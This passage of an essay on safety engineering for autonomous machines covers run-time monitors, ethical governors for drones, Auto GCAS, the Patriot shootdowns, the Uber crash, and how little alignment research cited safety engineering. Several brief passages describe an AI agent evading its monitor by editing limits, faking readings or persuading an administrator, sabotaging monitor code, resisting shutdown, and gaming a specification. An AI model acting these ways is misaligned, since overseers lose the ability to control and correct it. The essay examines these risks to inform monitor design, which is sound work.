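The proof holds only if these numbers are correct. If the complex controller accelerates at 3 m/s² during the delay, the car needs 43.2 meters to stop, so a sound switching rule has to allow for the worst command the controller could give. If the monitor checks the car's position only every 0.1 seconds, it may have to intervene another 2 meters earlier. If a wet road reduces braking to 4 m/s² and the monitor intervenes at 42 meters, the car crosses the line at about 9 m/s.

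A worn brake has the same effect as a wet road, and the backup controller uses the same brakes as the main one. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out that a physical failure can change how a machine responds, so that the original Simplex design no longer works. They propose a version for physical and software failures together.

### Proving what an agent intends

Fisher, Dennis and Webster, in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, argue that nobody will ever have an exact model of the real world, so they try to prove properties of the agent's choices instead of the results. In their design, ordinary control software flies an aircraft, for example, while a separate decision program chooses the destination and deals with faults. Programmers write this program as explicit beliefs, goals and plans. A model checker then explores every way the program could run and looks for any case in which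 the agent adopts an intention it believes will lead to something bad.

This resembles how people judge one another. If a robot hits someone because it believed the aisle was empty, Fisher and colleagues would call it "innocent", unlike a robot that knew someone was there and drove on. The person is injured either way, so the proof can't replace a working scanner. But at least for outcomes that someone has labeled as bad, the proof could rule out knowing misbehavior, which is what many alignment researchers fear most.

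The method needs a program whose beliefs and intentions people can read. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that the reasons for a neural network's actions are often opaque. They place such networks in the lower control layer and recommend mathematical analysis and simulation for that layer instead. If a neural network also makes the high-level decisions, the model checker has no written beliefs to examine.

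### What the proofs take for granted

| Approach | Assumption about the world | What people must list in advance | What the machine must not be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference monitor | Users are who they claim to be, and the hardware works | Permitted accesses | Alter or bypass the monitor |
| Weld and Etzioni | Complete knowledge, no outside changes, predictable actions | Conditions to protect or restore | Rewrite its constraints |
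| Gordon | The automata describe what the agents really do | Forbidden actions and required responses | Skip the check after learning |
| Simplex | Speed, braking and delays stay within stated limits | Forbidden states | Influence the switch, its sensors or the backup |
| Fisher and colleagues | None, for proofs about choices alone | Outcomes that count as bad | Act outside the decision program |

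Newer methods relax the assumption that the world model is exact. *Ellipsoidal Set-Theoretic Design of Robust Safety Filters for Constrained Linear Systems* (Pordal, Sharifi and Baniasad, 2025) gives a guarantee that holds for every disturbance up to a stated size. Its filter shifts gradually from the main controller to the backup as the machine approaches the edge of the safe region. In the car example, if engineers knew only that braking would be between 4 and 6 m/s², they would plan for 4 and have the monitor take over at 52 meters. But the stated limit is still an assumption. On ice that allowed only 1 m/s², the car would need 202 meters, and a monitor always set for ice would rarely let the main controller drive at normal speed.

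Better proof tools could make it practical to verify a larger monitor than Anderson's panel thought possible, but they don't help complete the list of forbidden states. Each forbidden state must also be measurable. Distance to a line is easy to measure, but there is no agreed formula for whether a customer has been misled.

Gordon's method is poorly suited to neural networks. She could prove that deleting one transition was harmless, but a single training step usually changes many of a network's weights at once, and none of those changes corresponds to removing an option. Simplex suits neural networks much better because its proof, like those of other run-time monitors, does not depend on how the complex controller works.

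This advantage disappears if the monitor depends on a neural network. A laser scanner can measure the distance to a wall. But if the car must stop for pedestrians and needs a neural network to recognize them, the guarantee holds only when the network recognizes them correctly.

A monitor is harder to isolate from a software agent than from a vehicle's controller. The Simplex proof covers any command the complex controller might give, including a hostile one, as long as the controller can affect the monitor only through its commands. A learned controller in a car has few other ways to affect a monitor that has its own sensors and processor. A software agent that can reach the computer running its monitor might edit the limits, supply false readings or persuade an administrator to relax the rules. The later proofs do not address whether a learner could have a reason to try.

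Anderson planned for sabotage, including during construction. A programmer could defeat a sound design by hiding a "trap door" in the monitor's code. He therefore wanted only people with security clearance to write the security functions, in a protected environment, with independent checks on the tools that turned their code into a running program. An AI system that helps write its own monitor, or the monitor of a similar system, would require at least the same precautions.

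## Simulations, flight tests and accident records

Every proof of this kind needs a list of things the machine must not do. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, took his list from the laws of war and from rules of engagement, the orders on when soldiers may fire. With money from the US Army, he built an "ethical governor", a program that checks each proposed attack before an armed drone can carry it out. The name comes from the governor on a steam engine, which limits the engine's speed.

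### An ethical governor for drones

Arkin and his colleagues Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan described a prototype in 2009. It handles a proposed attack in four steps:

1. It turns sensor data and mission information into statements, such as "the target is in a cemetery".
2. It compares the statements with a set of prohibitions. A single violation blocks the attack.
3. It looks for an obligation, such as an order to attack this kind of target in this area. Without one, the drone may not fire, even if nothing forbids the attack.
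4. It estimates the collateral damage for different weapons and release points, and looks for a combination that keeps civilian harm in proportion to the target's military importance. If there is none, it blocks the attack.

The drone therefore does not fire unless every step supports an attack, much as a fuze keeps a weapon inert until several conditions are met. In the wider design, an operator could overrule a refusal by accepting responsibility for the attack on the record.

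The team tested the governor in simulation. In one scenario, which resembles a real episode in Afghanistan in 2006, a drone finds Taliban fighters gathered at a funeral in a cemetery, and the governor blocks the attack because its rules protect cemeteries. In another, the drone finds enemy forces near civilian buildings, and the governor chooses a weapon and release point that limit the damage. The software worked as intended both times, but its designers had chosen the rules and the scenarios, so the runs show little more than that the program can apply its own rules.

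The simulation also labeled the fighters for the governor. Critics such as the computer scientist Noel Sharkey objected that identifying fighters was the hard part, because no sensor could reliably tell them from civilians. Suppose a recognition program correctly classifies 95% of fighters and 95% of civilians, and it scans 1,000 adults, of whom 20 are fighters. It flags 19 of the fighters, but also 49 of the 980 civilians, so about 72% of the people it flags are civilians. The governor would treat all 68 as lawful targets and leave the 49 civilians out of its collateral-damage estimate.

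Arkin did not claim to have solved recognition. He argued that robots needed only to do better than human soldiers, who sometimes kill civilians out of fear or revenge. In 2015 he still thought a ban on such weapons was premature. Doing better than human soldiers is a reasonable standard, but the simulations can't show whether a drone would meet it, because they left out the mistakes that matter most.

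### Robots with a separate ethical layer

A governor that can only block attacks cannot help a person who is already in danger. *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, by Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, argues that a robot should also be able to act on its own initiative when doing nothing would let someone come to harm. Weld and Etzioni made the least progress on this half of Asimov's law.

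The British roboticist Alan Winfield, who co-wrote the paper, had already tried a simpler version with Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu in 2014. One small wheeled robot acted as the rescuer, while others stood in for people and rolled toward a hole. The rescuer tested its possible moves in an onboard simulation of itself and its surroundings, then chose the one with the best predicted outcome.

When one "person" was in danger, the rescuer robot reliably intercepted it. With two in danger, the robot lost both in 14 of 33 runs because it kept switching between them until it was too late to reach either. A rule to stick with the first choice would probably have saved one of them in most of those runs, though a robot that never reconsiders could miss a change in the situation.

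The later design by Bremner and colleagues separates the ethical layer from the ordinary controller. The layer contains a planner that can propose rescues, a recorder like an aircraft's black box, and a decision module written as explicit beliefs, goals and rules. The researchers used a model checker to verify that the module obeys Asimov's three laws, which they chose as a familiar example rather than a workable code of ethics. They also ran a small case study on real robots. Their robot controller was the first of this type with formally verified ethical reasoning.

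Like the proofs by Fisher and colleagues, this proof covers the robot's choices, not their results. Those choices depend on the simulation's predictions, including an assumption about how people nearby will move.

Winfield and Dieter Vanderelst also showed that someone could make such an ethical robot competitive or aggressive with a small change to its code. Unlike a laser scanner that triggers the brakes, the robot must predict what a person wants and what would harm them in order to help, and the same predictions are useful for working against that person.

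### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, is the monitor that rescued the unconscious F-16 pilot in 2016. It keeps fighter jets from flying into the ground when the pilot doesn't react, a much narrower task than an ethical layer's. The system estimates the jet's path from satellite positioning and altitude data and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. According to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, an article in an Air Force magazine, it first prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot doesn't respond, it rolls the jet upright, pulls into a climb at five times the force of gravity, and hands back control.

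The system has to wait until almost the last moment to take over, because pilots fly low and dive steeply on purpose. In March 2021, an F-22 pilot lost sight of his opponent in a practice dogfight over the Pacific and let the jet dive while searching for him. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports, using Air Force figures, that the system took over at 4,520 feet, with the nose 42 degrees down and the jet traveling at about 800 miles per hour (1,173 feet per second).

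The jet was losing 1,173 × sin 42° = 785 feet of height every second, so it would have hit the water in under six seconds. The height needed to pull out is roughly

h = (v² / a) × (1 − cos γ)

where *v* is the speed, *γ* the dive angle and *a* the acceleration that bends the path upward. At five times the force of gravity, about four are left for this after gravity's own pull, which makes *a* about 129 feet per second squared. The formula then gives about 2,750 feet. The jet actually lost 2,790 feet before it leveled out at 1,730. The F-22's version works differently from the F-16's and may not pull exactly as hard, but the match shows how much of the problem is plain geometry.

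### Testing for false alarms

The designers gave the system three goals in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions came last because a system that took the controls during a low attack run could itself kill the pilot, and pilots would soon switch off one that kept interrupting them. An abstract of *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* likewise ranks avoiding nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. The researchers used a pilot-activated recovery system to determine what counts as a nuisance, presumably because it showed how late a pilot would still choose to pull up.

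Shapiro reports that testing ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries "without a single failure". The last flight went from Edwards Air Force Base in California to Death Valley and through the peaks and canyons of the Sierra Nevada. It tested whether the jet could fly low without unwarranted recoveries, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing*.

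The system succeeded in all 1,670 trials, but it could still sometimes fail. If the trials were independent and typical of real emergencies, engineers could be 95% confident that it fails less than once in about 560 activations (a rate of 3 divided by 1,670). This corresponds loosely to SIL 2 on the functional-safety scale for rarely used functions. The trial record is good evidence for a system that acts only when the pilot would otherwise probably die.

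The US Navy has since tested a related system for its older F/A-18 Hornets. *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet* (Briggs, 2026) describes 64 flights between 2023 and 2025, 16 of which focused on false warnings and recoveries over desert and mountains. The crews saw only minor anomalies across 177 test points, and none required a design change. The older Hornets have manual throttles, so this system can move the control surfaces but can't change the engine power.

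The testers also had to decide whether pilots should be able to overrule the system. Pilots insisted on having the final say, and the early test aircraft always let them override it. Mark Skoog, who worked on those tests, changed his mind about the override. In a summary published by the Dutch aerospace center NLR, he recalls that overriding the system in the wrong direction for 0.3 seconds could lose hundreds of feet of altitude. That is plausible because the F-22 over the Pacific was losing about 235 feet every 0.3 seconds before the pull-up began. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* confirms that the F-16 version still has an override. Although the system exists because pilots sometimes make fatal mistakes, the Air Force accepted some loss of protection to keep the pilot in charge.

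### How many it has saved

The latest published Air Force tally appears to be from 2022. It credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) still used that tally in November. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, counts 13 pilots in the 12 F-16s, presumably because one jet had two people on board. With one pilot in each F-22, the total would be 15 aircraft and 16 pilots. AFRL's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, which is probably an older count.

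Lockheed Martin accepts only one of the F-22 cases, citing a review by a Pentagon safety office. That would make the total 13 aircraft and 14 pilots. In a December 2016 case that the Air Force counts, the system never took control. The pilot heard its warning at 1,540 feet above the sea and recovered the jet himself. The Air Force calls this a save because he was disoriented and, without the warning, would probably have descended below his minimum altitude or hit the water. Such cases are also harder to judge because the F-22's software uses a minimum altitude set by the pilot instead of a terrain map that changes along the route.

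In 2016 the Air Force expected the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system to save at least 14 jets and ten lives over the rest of the fleet's service. By 2022 it had saved more than ten lives and nearly 14 jets. This record is impressive, but it doesn't give a success rate, for which the Air Force would also have to publish the crashes that the system failed to prevent. The research laboratory's claim that the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground is a statement about capability, not a measured result.

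The program almost ended before it saved anyone. Shapiro reports that the system was working by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted it based on accident data. In 2003 a military doctor, Pete Mapes, found that nobody had divided the accidents by the hours flown. When he did, he could show that most deaths in fighters came from pilots who reacted too late or were incapacitated, not from combat or mechanical faults.

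Other forces are now adopting the technology. In September 2026, Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reported that the Navy would begin fitting the system to its newer Hornets and to the Growler, their electronic-warfare version. On 2 December 2026, Walla's *בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reported that Lockheed Martin would supply a similar system for Israeli F-16s in a deal worth tens of millions of dollars.

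### The Patriot shootdowns

Auto GCAS software steps in when a pilot fails, whereas weapons and test cars usually rely on a person to step in when the software fails. The Patriot air defense system, whose software identifies approaching aircraft and missiles, relied on its operators in this way during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, by the defense analyst Scharre (2016), draws on official reports to reconstruct how the system shot down two friendly aircraft.

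In March 2003, a Patriot battery attacked a British Tornado after mistaking it for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Friendly aircraft carry a device that identifies them by radio, which should have prevented the attack. A task force of the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that identification "performed very poorly". Training exercises had shown the same problem many times, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

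The Patriot battery could not fire without a person's approval, and the operator gave it. Both crew members of the Tornado died. A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to recognize threats but not to spot false alarms. An internal US Army investigation criticized a culture of "trusting the system without question".

After this, the Army kept its Patriots on standby so that they could not fire automatically. On 2 April, a battery detected a false track that looked like a ballistic missile, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator switched the system from standby to ready to prepare for an attack. But the battery was in automatic firing mode, so it immediately launched a missile, which hit a nearby US Navy Hornet and killed the pilot. Investigators never established why the missile homed in on the Hornet.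 Scharre thinks the operator either didn't know about the firing mode or forgot it under pressure.

The first operator understood the question but trusted the machine's answer, so better training in doubting the software might have helped. The second didn't realize that the change to "ready" amounted to an order to fire, and needed a clearer display or a separate firing command.

The error rate depends heavily on the denominator. Patriots fired in 11 engagements during the campaign, so the two shootdowns gave an error rate of 18%, which Army investigators called unacceptable. But 60 batteries were deployed while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 missions, and the task force put the number of possible encounters with friendly aircraft in the millions. With two million encounters, the rate would be one fatal mistake per million. Someone deciding whether to trust a Patriot's recommendation to fire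 needs the first rate, while the second is more relevant to a pilot flying past a battery.

### The Uber test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. A safety operator sat behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and published its findings in 2019.

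The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was traveling at about 44 miles per hour (19.7 meters per second), so she was some 110 meters away. Braking hard, at 7 meters per second squared, the car could have stopped in about 28 meters.

The Uber car didn't brake because its software kept switching the woman's label between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of her movement that it needed to predict her path. The designers had also not allowed for people who cross outside a crosswalk. The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before an emergency maneuver in case of a false alarm. The car traveled about another 20 meters during that second, and by then a crash was unavoidable. In such cases the software sounded a warning and began to slow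 the car gently instead of braking hard.

The car, a Volvo, had its own automatic emergency braking. Uber disabled it whenever Uber's computer was driving, so that the two systems would not interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash for the investigators. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the speed at impact to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo was simulating its own product, but even if the system had done much worse, disabling it would still have been the most obvious missed chance to save Herzberg.

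The operator was looking at a phone for much of the trip and glanced up too late. The board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators, and too little action against "automation complacency", people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. After the crash it went back to two and left Volvo's braking switched on.

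Both Uber and the Air Force were trying to avoid false alarms. The Air Force had a terrain map and a formula for the last safe moment to pull up, so it could delay a recovery knowing what the delay would risk. Uber's software could not reliably identify what its sensors detected, and it paused for one second whether or not the car had that second to spare.

### Why people make poor backups for machines

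| Case | Backup | What the backup had to notice | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-22 over the Pacific | Software | The jet's path led into the sea | Under 6 seconds before impact |
| Patriot and Tornado | Operator | The software had misidentified an aircraft | About a minute |
| Patriot and Hornet | Operator | Switching to "ready" would fire a missile | None after the switch |
| Uber test car | Operator | The car was not braking for a pedestrian | 5.6 seconds, with no alarm until the last 0.2 |

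The software is the only successful backup in the table, and it had one of the shortest times to act. Boredom does not affect it, and it directly measures speed and altitude, which show when the pilot has failed. A person watching a machine has to stay alert through long periods in which nothing goes wrong. If a program misidentifies one object in 10,000 and an operator spends 20 seconds checking each object, the operator will spend more than 55 hours checking correct identifications for every error.

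Human supervisors can still be valuable if they have information the machine lacks. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real first strike would involve more than five missiles, and reported a malfunction. He was right; the system had misclassified sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches. By contrast, the Patriot operator who approved the attack on the Tornado had a minute to decide, and most of what he knew about the aircraft came from the system he was supposed to be checking.

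The Tornado case is a problem for the military rules on human judgment, including Directive 3000.09. A person approved the attack, so it would have complied with a rule requiring human approval of each attack.

### Can better engineering prevent such accidents?

Scharre argues that engineers can make accidents like these rarer but never rule them out. He builds on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which applies to systems that are both complex, so that parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so that one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in.

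Perrow's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid its indicator light. Then a pressure valve stuck open, and its indicator failed too. All this took 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve, and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one. Each fault was simple and preventable, but nobody had thought of the combination.

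Software adds to the difficulty because rigorous testing can still leave 0.1 to 0.5 errors per 1,000 lines of code. At that rate, the F-35 fighter, which has more than 20 million lines, would have 2,000 to 10,000 errors. NASA eliminated the errors in the space shuttle's software, but the shuttle had only about 500,000 lines, and Scharre considers the same effort unfeasible for much larger programs.

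Even very rare failures become likely with enough use. If each encounter with a friendly aircraft carries a chance *p* of a wrongful attack, the chance of at least one such attack in *N* encounters is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. If *p* is one in a million, that chance is 63% after a million encounters and 95% after three million.

He concludes that militaries should also ask how much harm a weapon could do before someone stops it, which he calls its damage potential. An American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes toward a radar that a person has picked. The Israeli Harpy searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours and picks the radar itself. If both have the same flaw in their targeting software, the Harpy is more likely to come across something it should not hit, but it can still destroy only one target. A reusable drone could keep attacking until it ran out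 of missiles. If 50 such drones carried four missiles each and shared the flaw, they could attack 200 wrong targets. Human soldiers also make terrible mistakes, but thousands of them are unlikely to make the same one at the same moment.

The argument about damage potential is stronger than the argument about inevitability. Any failure with a fixed chance above zero will happen eventually, so the theory does little to predict whether a weapon will have an accident every year or every thousand years. The Tornado case is also a weak example of an unforeseeable accident, because exercises had already exposed the identification problem. Scharre counts the identification failure and the operator's excessive trust as preventable. The second shootdown fits the theory better, because it required a false track, a forgotten firing mode and a missile that homed in on the wrong aircraft.

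He wants to keep a person in the loop as a fail-safe where possible. That person might not prevent the first mistake but could stop the second. This is a weaker claim than saying that human approval makes a weapon safe, and it is consistent with the Patriot record. But it depends on someone recognizing the first mistake before the next attack.

### The reply from weapon-safety practice

*Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (Hall, 2017) describes how the Pentagon's reviews handle these risks. Brian Hall, a retired Air Force colonel who analyzed autonomy programs for the Joint Staff, wrote the article to support the US position in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. He doesn't mention Scharre, but the article works as an answer to him.

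Hall agrees that risk grows with complexity and operators find it increasingly hard to predict what a system will do against an enemy who adapts. He proposes reviewing the weapon repeatedly. The office that wants an autonomous weapon must first decide whether the risk is acceptable for the expected benefit. Any munition that more than one armed service might use then needs a joint safety review, and initial safety work should be complete before full engineering development starts. Reviews continue for as long as the weapon is in service.

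The reviewers also rely on "key performance parameters", which are measurable requirements with a minimum value. Hall thinks three should be mandatory for autonomous weapons: protecting people, surviving attack, and exchanging data reliably with other systems. If a weapon falls below a safety minimum, the Pentagon can withdraw its approval of the requirement or reconsider the program.

This is a sensible way to manage known hazards, and unlike normal-accident theory, it gives a program manager a next step. It might also have caught something like the Patriot's identification problem, which was measurable and well known. The memorandum behind the joint review appears to date from 2005, judging by its number, so the 2003 shootdowns are not evidence of whether the process works.

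But the review's value depends on what it measures. The requirements Hall offers as illustrations concern speed and range, such as passing on target data within ten seconds, or ideally five. None limits how often a weapon may attack the wrong target. A Patriot could have met the ten-second requirement while sending its operator the wrong identification of the Tornado.

A limit on wrongful attacks would be as hard to test as the failure rate of a stop function. Confirming a limit of one per million encounters would take about three million realistic, error-free encounters, and a software update could invalidate the result. Scharre doubts that anyone can accurately predict the rate of such accidents in advance. Reviewers could instead limit the factors that determine the damage: missiles on board, hours in the air, the area a weapon may search, and how many weapons with the same software may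 operate at once. Inspectors can check all of these without knowing how the targeting software will fail.

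## How much contact there was: citations, co-authorship and shared events

Hall wrote about the risks of autonomous weapons a year after Scharre and didn't mention him, although both were writing for weapons policymakers. Missing citations are common even within a single debate, so the lack of a reference to NASA's patents in an alignment paper is only weak evidence that the two fields had little contact. It would be stronger evidence if alignment researchers had written about safety engineering without citing any safety engineers.

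### What the reference lists contain

*Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yampolskiy and Fox, 2012) called for "a new science of safety engineering" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at roughly human ability or above. Roman Yampolskiy was a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, and Joshua Fox was a research associate at the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. The paper has roughly 90 references, but none is a system safety textbook, a functional-safety standard or a military guide.

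Yampolskiy and Fox cite three publications by Diana Gordon as early work in their new field. Gordon proved which safety rules still hold when an agent changes its plans. She published the three under the surnames Gordon, Gordon-Spears and Spears, so a search for one surname could miss the others. Yampolskiy and Fox also list Weld and Etzioni among writers who had responded to Asimov's laws.

Neither citation led to much discussion. Yampolskiy and Fox argue that simple constraints on behavior "have no value" once an AI is smart enough to bypass them, and they want machines with safe goals instead. They credit Gordon with helping to start the field, but her method checks plans against fixed rules, which is the kind of constraint they reject. The credit makes some sense because they wanted safety mechanisms that would still work after thousands of rounds of self-improvement, and Gordon had at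 least studied which guarantees still hold after a change.

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) drew on far more outside work. It divides the problem of making AI robust into verification, validity, security and control. Verification means checking that engineers built the system correctly, and validity means checking that it was the right system to build.

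On verification, "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" cites Gordon and a paper by Fisher and Dennis's group, and adopts that group's idea of proving that a system acts correctly given what it knows. It also cites the rescuer robot built by Winfield, Blum and Liu, and a program at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, for writing military software with mathematical guarantees. It quotes Weld and Etzioni's warning that "society will reject autonomous agents" unless someone can make them safe.

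Russell and colleagues also describe both traditions' problems in one framework. They explain that a proof has the form "if the environment meets these assumptions, the behavior meets these requirements". A machine with a valid proof can still fail because the assumptions are false, as when a car's monitor assumes a dry road and the road is wet. It can also fail because the requirements are wrong. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner tasked with cleaning up as much dirt as possible, which keeps dumping its dirt and cleaning it up again. Engineers had studied the first kind of failure for decades, and the second is specification gaming.

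The next year, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), by six machine-learning researchers, set out five research problems that shaped much of the later work on AI safety. It surveyed 170 papers, according to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024). The 2016 paper has one sentence on Weld and Etzioni, and its related-work section has one short paragraph on engineers who study physical systems. There, Amodei and colleagues praise the formal verification of the US aircraft collision avoidance system, then note that such work had not focused much on modern machine learning.

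The table adds two texts from the engineering side, Sterritt's 2011 work on death by default and the Pentagon's 2021 guide.

| Text | Part checked | What it cites from the other tradition |
|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy and Fox, 2012 | All references | Gordon (three publications), Weld and Etzioni |
| Russell and colleagues, 2015 | First 80 of 85 numbered references | Gordon (one publication), Weld and Etzioni, Fisher and Dennis's group, Winfield's group, DARPA programs |
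| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Section on related work | Weld and Etzioni, verification of aircraft collision avoidance |
| Sterritt, 2011 | All references | Nothing |
| Department of Defense, 2021 | All references | Nothing |

In the parts checked, none of the three alignment papers cites a patent, a military safety guide, a robot standard or a system-safety textbook. All three do cite outside research from academic conferences, including some with military funding. So "little contact" is about right for patents, standards and guides, but too sweeping for the research literature.

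The absence of patents is weak evidence, because researchers seldom cite them. Sterritt co-invented the NASA designs, yet his own list of 31 references contains no patents. The absence of alignment research from the Pentagon's guide is also weak evidence, because the guide cites military, government and standards documents but no academic papers on any subject. The missing textbooks and standards are harder to excuse in a paper with "safety engineering" in its title.

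Three prominent alignment papers are also a very small sample, and not a random one. If a third of all alignment papers cited a robot standard, there would still be about a 30% chance, or (2/3)³, that none of three randomly chosen papers did.

### A near miss at NASA

Yampolskiy and Fox cite three publications by Gordon, two of which appeared in books co-edited by Hinchey, Sterritt's co-inventor on the NASA patents. Gordon's 2003 paper comes from the second workshop in a series on agent software, held in October 2002 in Greenbelt, Maryland, where NASA's Goddard center is. Sterritt and Hinchey presented their 2004 paper on self-destructing agents at the third workshop, and the volume from that workshop, the next in the series, covers stay-alive signals.

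Yampolskiy and Fox do not cite that paper. It is unclear from their reference list whether they never saw it or saw it and thought that a superintelligent machine would simply disable the mechanism.

The two groups were also linked through conferences and symposia. Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay "The Coming Technological Singularity", which Russell and colleagues cite on self-improving machines, comes from a symposium that NASA co-hosted in Ohio. In 2008 Yampolskiy published a paper on recognizing malicious software agents in the proceedings of a homeland defense conference in Florida. Sterritt opened his 2011 article on death by default with a newspaper report of warnings from a 2009 AI conference that people might lose control of computer systems. He used the report to motivate his own proposal.

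This evidence makes it hard to argue that the two groups could not have contacted each other, though none of it shows that anyone exchanged ideas.

But the two groups mostly attended different meetings, even though both were working on how to keep control of autonomous machines at about the same time. The Pentagon's team publicized its first safety precepts at a workshop for 300 people in March 2006, then at conferences on system safety, unmanned vehicles and defense engineering, according to slides from NDIA, a US defense industry association. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro spoke at the Singularity Summit in 2007. He is a main source for the argument that a machine pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, and he presented a version of it at the first conference on AGI in 2008.

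Little had changed on the military side by 2018. The partners Demmick and Fornoff listed for the revised precepts included the Air Force's safety directorate and the State Department, the latter in connection with United Nations talks on autonomous weapons.

### What the network studies measured

Several researchers have mapped AI safety using publication data, but they were not looking for weapon-safety engineers or patent holders. Juric and colleagues counted papers by topic, which shows how fast the field grew but not who worked with whom. They adjusted their searches until about 90% of the results were relevant. Searches for work on verifiability kept returning too many irrelevant results, so they dropped the topic. That is unfortunate, because most of the outside work Russell and colleagues cited was on verification.

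Juric and colleagues listed eight general surveys, three of which Yampolskiy co-wrote. None is a system-safety text, though one on testing machine-learning software comes fairly close. They also warned that the field's reliance on blog posts made reinvention more likely. This is reasonable, but they gave no example.

A much larger study, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), covers 2020 to 2025. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, used keywords and a language model to narrow these to 6,442 on AI safety or AI ethics, and then checked who had written papers together. In this study, "safety" means topics such as robustness, alignment and long-term risk, and "ethics" means fairness, accountability and present social harms.

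Their main result is that 83.1% of collaborations in a network of 4,564 authors, each with at least two papers, stay within safety or within ethics. Of these authors, 1,233 had written only on safety, 1,003 only on ethics, and 2,328 on both.

The headline figure seems to leave out the people with mixed work. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety authors' collaborations are with other safety authors, and that 68.2% of ethics authors' collaborations are with other ethics authors. Suppose these shares count only authors who work purely on one subject:

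1. For every collaboration between safety and ethics, there are 73.5 / 26.5 = 2.8 within safety.
2. There are also 68.2 / 31.8 = 2.1 within ethics.
3. That makes 4.9 out of 5.9 collaborations within one subject, which is 83.1%.

The same calculation reproduces their other overall percentages, so they very probably calculated the figure this way. If so, the result describes fewer than half of the authors in the network. Those authors are still strongly divided, since random pairing would put only about half of their collaborations within one subject. The other 51% had all done some work that touched both subjects, though for some it was only a keyword or two.

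Roytburg and Miller found that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the links between the two subjects. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations that stayed within one subject rose from 83.1% to 90.7%.

This split is between safety and ethics, so it is only indirect evidence about engineering. The twelve conferences cover machine learning, language processing, or AI safety and ethics, so the data don't include engineers' papers at system-safety conferences. At most, one can infer that AI safety researchers often didn't work with people who studied the same systems and attended the same conferences, so a gap between safety researchers and fuze engineers would not be surprising.

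A smaller project by social-science doctoral students mapped 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025. More than 95% of the papers' 1,815 authors belong to a single connected network. Universities, companies and nonprofits show almost no preference for working with organizations of their own type. The students measured this preference at 0.087, on a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 means complete separation.

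But they had chosen the papers by hand to represent what people in the field regard as its core literature, so a patent or a military guide had almost no chance of being included. One reader thought the list was much too short and guessed that adding papers from a few fellowship programs would bring it to 400 or 500. The project is useful for seeing how people inside the field work together, but not for finding out who was left out.

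### People and papers that connected the two

Some people tried to bring the two sides together. In August 2014, MIRI published *Groundwork for AGI safety engineering* (MIRI 2014), an introduction that discussed verification and validation, the methods engineers use to check that a system meets its requirements and serves its purpose. The version posted on a forum for people already interested in the subject began with a note that this discussion was "probably the only part that will be new to regulars here".

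That short note is some of the best evidence for limited contact, because it comes from inside the alignment community. MIRI expected its regular readers to know the arguments about superintelligent machines but not the methods engineers were using to check autonomous software. The post also shows that someone at MIRI had looked into those methods.

Computer security was another point of contact. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) argued that AI safety could improve by using ideas from security experts. The second author is presumably the spelling checker in Microsoft Word, since it is listed as "M. S. Spellchecker", with a Microsoft address and an email account called "msspell". A program that builds co-authorship networks would still count the paper as a collaboration between the University of Louisville and Microsoft.

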